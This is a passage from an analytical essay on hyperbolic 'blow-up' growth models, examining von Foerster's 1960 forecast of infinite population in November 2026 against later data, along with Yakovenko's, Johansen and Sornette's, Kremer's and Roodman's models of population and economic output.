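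Kendiukhov's actual reason is the size of the change, since AI that advanced would affect everything else. This could be a good reason, but it has little to do with blow-up. An exponential curve would also eventually pass any level of AI high enough to transform the economy. The blow-up curve adds a date by which this must happen, if the curve holds long enough. Even then, one would have to know which level is high enough, and Kendiukhov concedes that finding out requires studying AI itself.

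On a more modest reading, the singularity is a sign that the model will break down. Ord notes that physicists often treat singularities this way, as signs of where some behaviour missing from the model must take over. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Kendiukhov quotes, likewise expect a change of regime. Roger Koppl and his co-authors, whom Bellina and colleagues quote, write that a singularity would mark "the point at which our model no longer applies". The curve then supports one forecast about the world, which is that the growth law must fail before t* if the quantity cannot become infinite. But the law might fail long before t*, and the curve doesn't show what will replace it.

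Bellina and colleagues object even to this use of the date. They consider t* practically unrelated to any slowdown, because their models leave out the limits that would slow the growth. That seems slightly too strong. If the growth is hyperbolic, it must stop following the law by t* at the latest, although t* is a poor estimate of when it will.

They also argue that replacing the continuous curve with discrete steps makes it possible to forecast past the singularity. For the milestones, they start with a 45-year interval in 1970 and recalculate the rate after each milestone, which gives milestones around 2015, 2045 and 2065. The last falls after the continuous curve blows up in about 2058. They call the 2065 forecast purely speculative, but conclude that the concept of a singularity does not apply to the discrete model.

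Their own calculation still has a blow-up, however. Each interval is about two-thirds as long as the one before, so the intervals have a finite sum, which is Ord's Zeno condition. Continuing the calculation puts infinitely many milestones before about 2103. The steps therefore postpone the blow-up by some 45 years.

### Calculating what follows a break

Physicists can sometimes calculate what happens after a singularity. When a thin thread of liquid breaks into drops, surface tension squeezes the thread at its narrowest point until the radius there reaches zero, so one divided by the radius goes to infinity in finite time. The Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for viscous flow, have a singularity at that moment.

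*Theory of Drop Formation* gives solutions for the flow both before and after the break. Afterwards the liquid is in two pieces, each with a new tip that rapidly pulls back. Liquid some distance away hardly moves in the last instants before the break, so the solution for the two pieces must match the earlier flow there, and only one solution does.

This works even though the equations stop being valid shortly before the break. According to *Hydrodynamic Singularities*, forces between molecules become important when the thread is between 10 and 100 nanometres thick, and in even thinner threads the idea of a sharp surface no longer makes sense. The thinning thread is also very sensitive to random thermal motion. But these last stages are so short and occupy so small a region that they don't affect the flow farther away. One can therefore predict how the two pieces will retract without knowing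 exactly how the last few molecules separated.

The thread's behaviour also becomes simpler in one respect as it nears the break. *Stability of similarity solutions of viscous thread pinch-off* (2021) reports that simulations and experiments both point to a universal shape near the break that shrinks without changing form. The details can still be complicated, and a thread may break into drops of several sizes.

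But a singularity in an equation need not correspond to any such event. Eggers, in *Singularities in droplet pinching with vanishing viscosity*, studied a simplified model without viscosity, in which the slope of the thread's surface becomes infinite while the thread still has some thickness. The model therefore fails before the thread breaks, and someone who had only this model might mistake the date of its singularity for the date of the break.

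The thread shows that forecasting past a singularity is sometimes possible, but it may be a poor guide to the growth of an economy or of AI. Physicists can forecast past the break because it is confined to a tiny neck, and the rest of the liquid keeps following known equations. A sudden rise in AI capability might affect almost everything a forecaster cares about, leaving no unaffected region from which to start the calculation.

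### When the future depends on how the singularity is smoothed

Elsewhere in physics the results are mixed. Drivas and Mailybaev mention collisions between point masses, where the gravitational force goes to infinity. Mathematicians have found natural ways to continue the motion after two bodies collide, and after three or four collide in special cases. In a compressible gas, a smooth wave can steepen until its slope becomes infinite. In one dimension, adding a little viscosity and then letting it shrink to zero selects a single continuation, in which the wave becomes a shock with a jump in velocity. For an incompressible fluid in three dimensions, a similar rule, that the flow must lose energy, does not select a single continuation.

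Drivas and Mailybaev study the general problem using equations whose solutions reach a certain point in finite time. They call this a blow-up, although the solution stays finite. The equation is not smooth enough at that point for the usual theorem guaranteeing a single solution to apply, so infinitely many paths may lead away from it.

The power laws of the previous section have the same kind of singularity if one follows x = 1/A, which reaches zero when A reaches infinity. The law dA/dt = kA^p then becomes

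dx/dt = −k·x^(2−p).

For every p above 1, the exponent 2 − p is below 1, which is the condition Drivas and Mailybaev use. The growth law applies only to positive x, so it does not determine what x does after it reaches zero.

To choose among the possible paths, Drivas and Mailybaev smooth the equation inside a small circle around the singular point, solve it, and then shrink the circle to nothing. In one of their examples, every solution that starts in the left half of a plane reaches the singular point at the centre. With one way of smoothing, these solutions all leave along the same line to the right, and small changes in the smoothing don't affect this path. Drivas and Mailybaev find this counterintuitive because the original equation seems to stop determining the solution at the singular point, yet it still determines what happens afterwards.

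A very different smoothing of the same equation keeps the solution at the centre forever. In a third case, the paths leading away from the centre are spirals that differ only in how far they have turned. Smoothing then narrows the possibilities to this family of spirals but doesn't determine which one the solution follows.

The outcome can also be random. Suppose a particle starts at x = 0 and follows the law from the turbulence example, which pushes it away from zero on either side. Without noise, it could stay there for any length of time before leaving. If we add random noise and let its strength shrink toward zero, the particle leaves at once, going left or right with equal probability, and after one unit of time it is 0.544 away from zero. A forecaster can't predict which side it will be on, however weak the noise.

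Drivas and colleagues prove a more general version. They consider equations whose behaviour after the singularity is chaotic in a suitable sense, and smooth them in a way that includes a small random element. As the smoothed region shrinks to nothing, the path remains random, but its probabilities approach definite values that are the same for every smoothing in the class they consider. A forecaster could not predict the individual path but could still calculate how likely each range of outcomes is.

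For a growing population, the counterpart of smoothing is whatever changes the growth law at very high levels. Suppose two populations both follow dA/dt = 0.1A² from 1 to 1,000, after which one levels off and the other runs out of food and falls by half. Their records are identical until t = 9.99, so fitting a hyperbola to either record up to that point would give the same blow-up date. Those records could not show which population was about to collapse, but checking the food supply might.

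## The 1960 forecast that world population would diverge in 2026

On 4 November 1960 the journal *Science* published the best-known forecast of a blow-up date. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over two thousand years, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. Their date has now passed, so we can compare the curve with the actual population from 1960 to 2026.

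### Why a larger population might grow faster

The paper starts from productivity, its term for births minus deaths per person per year, which is the same as the proportional growth rate. Biologists usually assume that productivity falls as a population becomes denser, because individuals compete for food and predators find them more easily. If it falls linearly with density, the population follows a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

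Von Foerster and his co-authors suggested that people might be an exception because they communicate. Creatures that can't communicate are like players in a game where one player's gain is roughly another's loss. People can form coalitions, and in the limit the whole population acts as a single player whose opponent is nature. A larger population could then be a more effective coalition, with better living conditions and less to fear from natural hazards. Von Foerster's team cited the growth of cities and of mass communication as evidence.

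They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises as a power of the population N. This gives the law dN/dt = kN^p with a growth exponent p above 1, which always has a blow-up date. Data that looked exponential would have pushed the date very far into the future, but no data could have removed it. The argument about coalitions makes the assumption more plausible, but it is not a test. Growth would also accelerate if larger populations produced more new ideas, as the economist Michael Kremer later proposed.

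### Fitting the curve

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and tried to exclude figures that one source had merely copied from another. They used world totals because migration and local fluctuations affect these less than the totals for single regions. They then chose the constants that made the squared differences between curve and data as small as possible:

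N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990,

where t is the year. The typical (root mean square) deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%. The power 0.990, give or take 0.009, equals 1/(p − 1), so p is about 2.01 and the growth is very close to the squared law. Roughly speaking, the population is 180 billion divided by the number of years left.

On this curve, the population always doubles in about half the time remaining before it reaches infinity. In 1960 the doubling time was 33 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that it would have fallen to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

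The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that "it was a joke" and pointed out that the paper gives the date with an error of plus or minus 5.50 years, a range from May 2021 to May 2032.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" nevertheless makes serious claims for the date. It says that, with the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It puts its own error at about 10 years. Since the date was still in the future, these numbers measure agreement with the paper's own estimate. Such close agreement between estimates made centuries apart would still be impressive, but the paper does not show the calculations.

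They also argued that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last data point. The 4% is the 69 years from 1958 to 2027 divided by the 1,958 years since the start of the calendar. Measured by population, the extrapolation runs from under 3 billion people to infinity.

Running the curve backwards gives 200,000 people a million years ago, a figure von Foerster, Mora and Amiot offered for fun. It gives a single person about 200 billion years ago, but the estimate they cited for the age of the universe was only 24 billion years. They explained that their assumption that people communicate with one another loses its meaning so far back. So they accepted that their law fails for very small populations, but didn't consider that it might also fail for large ones.

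They trusted the curve to hold in the future because population had stayed close to it through several technological revolutions. People had developed enough technology to feed themselves for over 100 generations, and the authors concluded "with considerable confidence" that this would continue for at least three more. This led to the paper's most famous prediction, that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving.

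As a remedy, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold world population at a chosen level. They calculated that this would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 value, or slightly more than two children per family.

### A projection or a forecast?

Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe humanity would breed itself to infinity in 66 years, and that he was using the equation to draw attention to accelerating growth. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian MacEachern draws on von Foerster's papers, which show that an early plan for the article had people "choke" rather than be squeezed to death. MacEachern also found that von Foerster wrote a withering rebuttal to a critical letter, then hurriedly revised it when he learned that the letter was a joke. Von Foerster defended the article in public but never wrote about human population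 again.

Many demographers objected to the forecast. Critics called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" in letters published in *Science*, according to MacEachern's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (SciTechDaily, 2026). In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote in the same journal that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

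The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* includes Dorn's verdict and a more specific objection, that the population's doubling time can't fall below the nine months of a pregnancy. This is true, but the limit is very loose, because the doubling time on the curve doesn't reach nine months until May 2025, when there would already be about 120 billion people.

The birth rate sets a much tighter limit. In 1960 there were roughly 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, so even if nobody had died, the population could not have grown by more than 3.5% a year. The curve passes that growth rate in 1998, at a population of about 6.5 billion. To follow the curve beyond that point, humanity would have needed a higher birth rate than in 1960. Much of the acceleration in the mid-20th century came from falling death rates, which can't fall below zero. If the growth rate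 has an upper limit, the population can grow at most exponentially, so it can't reach infinity in finite time.

The authors answered their critics in April 1962 with an article whose title Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, gives as "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what would follow from certain assumptions, while a forecaster also claims that the assumptions will hold. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection, because it says that the population will approach infinity *if* it keeps growing as it has, so later events cannot refute it. But the authors also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years and that they were confident about the next three generations. It is fair to check these claims because they are forecasts.

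### The growth rate left the curve first

The formula predicts both population size and growth rate, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the blow-up date. The table compares both predictions with rounded United Nations (UN) estimates, with populations in billions. The last column shows the blow-up date calculated from each year's actual growth rate, using the same exponent.

| Year | Population: formula | Population: actual | Growth rate: formula | Growth rate: actual | Blow-up date from actual rate |
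|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2012 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2027 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2045 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% | 2076 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 1.0% | 2119 |

Judged only by the size of the population, the forecast looked impressive for decades. There were more people than the formula predicted until around 1993, by MacEachern's dating. Umpleby's bibliography includes a 1975 article by James Serrin called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and one of his own from 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to MacEachern, textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation from the 1960s to the 1980s, usually at face value. In 2000 the formula was about 12% too high, and by 2020 it gave more than three times the actual population.

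The growth rate provided evidence against the formula much earlier than the population did. It peaked in the early 1960s, only a few years after the paper came out and around three decades before the population fell behind the curve. According to the Slovenian news site 24ur, in *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, Cohen said that von Foerster's picture was correct just at the moment when it stopped being correct, and that nobody knew this at the time. By the mid-1970s, almost two decades before the population fell behind, the actual rate had fallen to the formula's, and in 1990 it was a third lower.

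The delay arises because the size of a population reflects all its past growth. During the 1960s and early 1970s, world population grew faster than the formula predicted, and by 1975 it was about 13% above the predicted size. Growth then dropped below the formula's rate, but the population remained larger than predicted until the 1990s. In 1987 it was still ahead of the forecast, although it had been growing more slowly than the formula required for about twelve years.

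Growth rates are an imperfect test because they depend on small differences between uncertain totals, and a famine or a baby boom can change them for a few years. A forecaster in 1970 could reasonably have taken the first decline for a temporary dip. By 1990 this was much harder to believe, because the hypothesis was that more people produce faster growth, and the growth rate had fallen while the population rose from about 3 billion to over 5 billion.

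The last column shows the same failure in the calculated blow-up date. If a hyperbola had been the right law, this date would have stayed near 2027. Instead, it moved from 2012 to 2119, passing through 2027 in the 1975 calculation. Since the 1970s, the date has moved more than a decade later with each decade that passed.

The margin of ±5.50 years did not allow for any of this. Moving the blow-up to the end of the range, in May 2032, and keeping the other constants the same still gives 14.8 billion people for 2020, almost twice the actual number. The margin describes how far scatter in the old estimates could shift the date if the population follows a hyperbola, but doesn't include the chance that it would stop following one. No statistical treatment of those 24 estimates could have measured that chance, because they came from a period when growth was speeding up. Estimating it would have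 required other evidence, such as how family size changes when most children survive.

The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to MacEachern, which is almost exactly the cut the paper called for. But the paper doesn't deserve much credit as a warning that people heeded, because nobody built a peoplo-stat and the growth rate began to fall too soon after 1960. The population is also still growing despite the cut. People live longer than in 1960, so fewer births are needed to balance the deaths, and many countries still have large numbers of young adults starting families.

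### Yakovenko's re-analysis

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the exercise in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), using data from 10,000 BCE, when there were about 4.5 million people, to 2023, when there were 8.062 billion. He criticises the 1960 method of plotting the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time left. That plot helps find the exponent, but it is poor at identifying the blow-up date, which one has to choose before drawing it. He instead plots 1/N, where N is the population, against the year and looks for a straight line.

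The straight line covers a much shorter period than the 1960 paper claimed.

| Period | Growth | Blow-up date if it had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | roughly exponential | none |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 CE | faster than exponential | 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | hyperbolic | 2030 |
| since 2000 | slower than the hyperbola | none |

In the earliest period, the population took about 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7. For the long middle period, Yakovenko uses a law that adds an exponential term and a squared term,

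dN/dt = N/T + N²/C,

where T and C are constants. While the population is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. Later the second term takes over and the curve heads for a blow-up. Around 1700 the population began to grow about four times as fast as this law predicted, and the blow-up date jumped forward by eleven centuries.

This casts doubt on the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. Someone who fitted Yakovenko's curve in 1700 would have expected the blow-up in 3130, so it is hard to see how Elizabeth, who died in 1603, could have come within 110 years of 2026. Part of the disagreement comes from the data. For the year 0, the 1960 formula gives 95 million people and Yakovenko's curve gives about 190 million. Nobody took a world census then, and estimates that can differ by a factor of two provide little support for any particular growth law. If hyperbolic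 growth began only around 1700, it had lasted about ten generations by 1960, rather than the hundred that seemed to justify confidence in the forecast.

Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose nearly linearly with population, by about 18 parts per million for every billion people added. He thinks that fuel allowed the population to grow and that a larger population extracted more fuel. The linear relationship is compatible with this, but it would look the same if a larger population extracted more fuel and fuel had not allowed the population to grow.

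### From an infinity to a peak

Since a population cannot be infinite, Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola C/(t* − t) with

N = C / √((t* − t)² + τ²),

where C is now 263 billion, t* is 2030 and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030, τ makes almost no difference and the curve is a hyperbola. In 2030 the first term under the root vanishes, and the population reaches a maximum of C/τ, or 8.23 billion. Afterwards it falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062. The curve stays close to the population data from 1700 to 2023.

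The choice of formula strongly affects the forecast. Yakovenko reports that 2040 and 2050, which Johansen and Sornette also considered, allow decent fits to the data up to 2000. He prefers 2030 because the later dates are incompatible with his way of rounding off the infinity. Sergei Kapitza, another physicist, rounded it off differently, so that population levels off instead of falling. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's curve because it requires the yearly increase in population to peak at t*, but it had already peaked by about 2000. This is a good objection to Kapitza's curve, but it does not show that the population will fall after 2030.

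Recent figures suggest that the forecast is too low. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the current population at around 8.3 billion, already above the maximum of 8.23 billion predicted for 2030. The comparison is not exact, because DeGeurin cites UN figures, which are slightly higher than the World Bank figures Yakovenko fitted. But even on the World Bank's figures, staying below that maximum would require growth of no more than 24 million people a year between 2023 and 2030, and the population has recently been growing by around 70 million a year.

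Checking the growth rate would again have revealed the problem sooner. Yakovenko's curve closely matches the size of the population for three centuries, but its growth rate peaks in about 1998 at roughly 1.6% a year. The actual rate peaked more than three decades earlier, at over 2%. For 2026 the curve gives about 0.4%, around half the real figure.

The predicted decline is even harder to accept. For the population to fall from 8.23 to 5.82 billion in 32 years, deaths would have to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year. About 60 million people die each year now. Deaths will increase as populations age, but births would still have to drop to a small fraction of today's number, or some catastrophe would have to happen.

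Yakovenko explains why the acceleration stopped when it did by arguing that population cannot grow substantially in less than a human lifetime. On a hyperbola, the characteristic growth time (one divided by the growth rate) equals the time left before the curve diverges, so it was 300 years three centuries ago and would now be almost zero. On his curve, it never falls below 64 years, about the length of a life. But world population grew by more than 2% a year in the 1960s, which corresponds to a growth time of less than 50 years, so the length of a life does not seem to be the limit that stopped the acceleration.

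UN demographers expect a much later peak, at about 10.3 billion in 2084 (Cuthbertson, 2026, *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today. Here’s why*). They calculate births and deaths separately for each age group, so their method accounts for the many young people who have yet to have children. Yakovenko's formula does not include age. This is a strong reason to prefer the UN's projection for the next few decades. Its projection for later in the century depends on how many children people will want, which is much less certain. Yakovenko points out that the UN lowered its forecasts between 2017 and 2022, and he expects it to lower them further. He also says that his main findings would not change if the peak came a decade or two later than he predicts. A peak in the 2040s seems far more plausible than one in 2030, though it would still be well before 2084.

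### What people said when the date arrived

Much of the press coverage in autumn 2026 draws on a few pieces. *Science* ran a feature on its 1960 paper in October, and The Week and Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) both reported on that feature. SciTechDaily reprinted MacEachern's essay for The Conversation, and IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) repeats several of its points. *Popular Science* published DeGeurin's article on 13 October, and 24ur retold it in Slovenian. The technology site Ars Technica published its own account, judging by UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster*, which summarises it and includes quotations from MacEachern and from Cohen's interview with *Popular Science*.

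Accounts of the forecast sometimes misstate its growth law. UA.News writes that von Foerster assumed exponential growth, but a population growing exponentially stays finite at every date. At a constant 2% a year, the 3 billion people of 1960 would have become about 11 billion by 2026.

Most of the articles treated the date as a curiosity and explained that the forecast no longer held because birth rates had fallen. DeGeurin noted that in dozens of countries the worry is now too few births. Cuthbertson reported a similar concern among economists, who fear stagnation and overburdened health systems.

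The forecast's margin of error extends to May 2032, so an uneventful 13 November 2026 would not strictly refute it. But at the present growth rate of under 1% a year, the population would take more than 70 years to double.

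## World economic output: random shocks and changes of regime

The growth rate of world population has been falling since the 1960s, but growth in world economic output has slowed much less. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while population rose by about a quarter. Economists also have a theory of why growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, so the case for a blow-up in output doesn't have to depend only on how well a curve fits past data.

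### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

In Kremer's 1993 model, more people have more ideas, and better ideas let the same land feed more people. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, present his model as a few assumptions about population L and technology A:

1. Income per person stays at subsistence level, because people turn any gain into more children.
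2. Output is proportional to (AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1, so doubling the population less than doubles output.
3. Each person improves technology at a rate proportional to its present level, so dA/dt = bLA for some constant b.

Under the first two assumptions, L has to be proportional to A^((1−α)/α). If α is 1/3, for example, L is proportional to A², and a 1% improvement in technology supports 2% more people. The third assumption makes technology grow at the proportional rate bL. Population grows (1−α)/α times as fast, so

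dL/dt = ((1−α)/α)·bL².

This is the squared law, with a growth exponent p of 2.

Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years, comparing the growth rate between successive estimates with the size of the population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that Kremer's data up to 1960 give p = 2.22, with a standard error of 0.11. The model also predicts that technology advanced faster in more populous regions while oceans kept them apart. This fits the differences between the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and Eurasia and Africa taken as one region. The evidence is weak because there are only four regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals, but this test does not depend on the shape of a curve.

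Feedback between population and technology does not always produce a blow-up. Kremer adapted his model from one by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which the two also reinforce each other but growth rates depend on their logarithms. Roodman points out that the solutions to Lee's model are double exponentials, which never reach infinity in finite time. The blow-up therefore comes from Kremer's particular equations rather than from the feedback alone.

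### When richer people stop having more children

Kremer's first assumption no longer holds. The average woman had about 5 children in the early 1950s and about 2.5 in the late 2010s, even though incomes had risen a great deal. Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) is about this change. If population stays constant, then under the third assumption technology grows at the constant rate bL. Growth is then exponential, so people keep getting richer but there is no blow-up date.

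If ideas get harder to find, a constant population cannot sustain even exponential growth. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population in the most plausible models. These models can explain why the growth rate has not increased since 1880, but they produce super-exponential growth if more output leads to more people.

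Investment could complete the feedback loop without extra births. Suppose knowledge A and capital K (buildings and equipment) produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to A^θ·K^β, and people invest a fixed share of output in more capital. Johansen and Sornette show that with a constant population, both A and K reach infinity in finite time if θ + β is greater than 1. For example, θ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 would be enough, although knowledge alone would not reach infinity in finite time with θ = 0.7. Falling birth rates therefore prevented this kind of growth only if investment cannot make up for the missing people.

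### One date for population and the economy

Johansen and Sornette looked for a single date at which growth curves fitted to several records would reach infinity. They used world population and estimated world output over two thousand years, the Dow Jones share index extended back to 1790, the S&P index from 1871, and four regional and global share indices from the 20th century. They concluded that population and the economy were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take 10 years.

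For most of these series, they had to choose the date before fitting the curve. They report that when they left the date free, many different curves fitted almost equally well. The table gives the power, 1/(p − 1), that they found in the hyperbolic formula for three of the share indices.

| Assumed blow-up date | Dow Jones | S&P | World index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 0.68 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| 2050 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
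| 2060 | 0.86 | 1.40 | 1.14 |

A later date always goes with a larger power. As in the 1960 formula, the growth rate is the power divided by the time left, so a growth rate of 2% could mean a power of 1 with 50 years left or 1.2 with 60. Data that establish only the recent growth rate cannot separate the two. For the world index, the power divided by the years left in 2000 is close to 2% for each of the three dates. (Yakovenko attributes the exponents 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 to world population with dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, but Johansen and Sornette's captions assign them to this share index.)

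World population shows the same trade-off. The 1960 fit gave a power of 0.99 and a date of 2026 for reaching infinity. Johansen and Sornette's simplest fit with a free date gave a power of 1.9 and a date of 2078.

To narrow the range, they multiplied the hyperbola by a wave that is regular in the logarithm of the time left before the blow-up, so each cycle is about 1/2.7 as long as the one before. If one peak came 1,000 years before the blow-up, the next would come 370 years before it, then 137, then 51. Singularities in physics often come with such waves, and the two researchers had found similar patterns before stock-market crashes. With the wave included, the typical error for population fell to about a quarter of what it had been, and the blow-up date moved to 2056. But the formula then had seven adjustable constants for 19 data points, so the closer fit is weak evidence that the waves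 are real.

They also repeated the fit with the latest observations removed.

| Last year of population data | Blow-up date |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 |
| 1980 | 2043 |
| 1990 | 2043 |
| 1998 | 2056 |
| 1999 | 2062 |

The fit to data up to 1970 put the blow-up 64 years away, and the fit to data up to 1999 still put it 63 years away. Johansen and Sornette set aside the 1970 fit as discrepant, and their margin of 10 years roughly covers the dates from the other fits. As with the 1960 formula, the predicted date moved later as data were added, which suggests that population had already stopped following the curve.

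The agreement between population and the economy is also less impressive than it looks. They fitted the level of population, but the logarithms of output and share prices. If the logarithm of a quantity A follows a hyperbola, A grows at a rate proportional to A(log A)², so the two sets of curves have different growth laws. For the Dow Jones, their best fit put the singularity in 2053, but two of the five fits that met their criteria put it in 2007 and 2009. They extrapolated the best fit to between 36,000 and 40,000 points in 2018–2020, while warning that it would become unreliable closer to the singularity. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600.

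Johansen and Sornette read the date as the centre of a change of regime. They compared the change to the end of a spinning coin's motion, when friction stops an acceleration that would otherwise continue without limit. They argued that it had already begun in 1970, when population growth peaked, because the 80 years between then and the date are only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. They sketched several outcomes, including a severe recession, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and renewed growth through settling other planets. On this reading, the date hardly constrains the forecast, because even a slowdown 80 years earlier counts as support for the forecast.

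### Roodman's random shocks

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted a model with room for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. His equation for gross world product Y, the value of everything the world produces in a year, is

dY = (sY^p + δY) dt + σY^((p+1)/2) dW.

The term sY^p is the power law from earlier sections and represents reinvesting output in things that raise later output. The term δY lets productive capacity decay at a constant percentage rate, as when people forget skills. In the last term, dW is a random step, as likely to be up as down, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose the exponent (p+1)/2 because it gives the equation an exact solution, and he warns that this choice may misstate how random history has been.

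Shocks have lasting effects in this model. A plague lowers output, and a smaller economy then grows more slowly. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) shows twenty simulated histories that all start in 10,000 BCE. Output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE in one of them and has still not done so by 5000 CE in others.

Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BCE, when output was $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 prices), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The fit gives p = 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make a blow-up possible but not inevitable, but in the fitted model, starting from 2019, the probability that output never blows up is about 1 in 10^69. The median blow-up date is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Like the margin in the 1960 forecast, that range holds only if the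 equation is right.

The median date also depends on the choice of data. With a series that starts a million years ago, it is 2060 if Roodman includes every year since 1950, and 2041 if he includes only about one year in ten. He prefers the sparser data because output tends to return to its trend after a good or bad year, which can make the long-run acceleration look weaker. With the million-year series and annual data, the estimated chance that humanity would never take off is 98%. Roodman is sure the model is incomplete, and suggests that it may be substantially so, or that we may have been lucky, since only a surviving civilisation could do the calculation.

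Researchers also disagree about the form of the output curve. With Roodman's exponent, output varies roughly as 1/(t* − t)^1.8. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth (2012)* describes output up to 1973 as "quadratic-hyperbolic", meaning a power of 2. According to *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research (2017)*, one divided by output fell in a straight line until the early 1900s, which implies a power of 1.

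### How well the model predicted later periods

Roodman tested his equation by fitting it to the data up to one date and simulating output up to the next. When he used data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data for each test included all the earlier growth. But the four results since 1990 were low.

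If the equation were right, the 14 test results would be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The chance of three in a row above the 90th percentile would be about 1%. Roodman concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts. I therefore give little weight to the fact that actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories simulated from 10,000 BCE.

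Without shocks, a blow-up in 2047 would require output to grow by nearly 9% a year in 2026, but actual growth is about 3%. With the same exponent, the average growth rate from 2000 to 2019 implies a blow-up around 2059, and the present rate implies one in the 2080s, so the implied date is getting later, as it is for population.

### What Roodman concluded from the infinities

Roodman does not believe that output can become infinite, but he thinks dismissing the prediction would be a mistake. One reason is that acceleration follows easily from standard economics. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. If reinvestment also quadruples, each input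 gains 4 units in the next generation, rising from 2 to 6. Output is then 6 × 6 = 36, so it grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

The usual textbook model, by the economist Robert Solow, does not reach infinity in finite time because it assumes that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Roodman argues that such models produce steady growth only because economists build it in. Solow objected to models that do reach infinity, saying it was one thing to claim that a quantity will eventually pass any bound, and quite another "that it will exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

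Evidence also supports steady growth, since output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman replies that nobody has an equally simple theory of why growth should be so steady, and that two centuries may be a temporary departure from a longer trend. This is possible, but the data for recent centuries are by far the best. One commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* thought the later failure of a model that had fit well needed little explanation, calling it "the natural fate of models of early growth of anything".

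Roodman concludes that if the long-run pattern continues, another economic explosion will come, most plausibly through AI, and that it could be very large without being infinite. He also takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could collapse as well as explode. When he added natural resources that growth depletes to his model, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. This second conclusion seems more secure because it does not depend on a date, but it is much less specific.

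### Hanson's sequence of exponentials

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed that the economy has moved through a few periods of roughly exponential growth, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry. His data cover two million years. In each period after the first, the economy grew more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before.

His model adds exponentials together, and the growth rate of such a sum can rise. Suppose one part of an economy starts at 1,000 and doubles every 1,000 years, while another starts at 1 and doubles every 20 years. The total grows at 0.07% a year at first, 0.17% after a century, 1.7% after two centuries and 3.3% after three. Growth then levels off near 3.5%. Someone who saw only the first three centuries could easily mistake the acceleration for the start of a blow-up.

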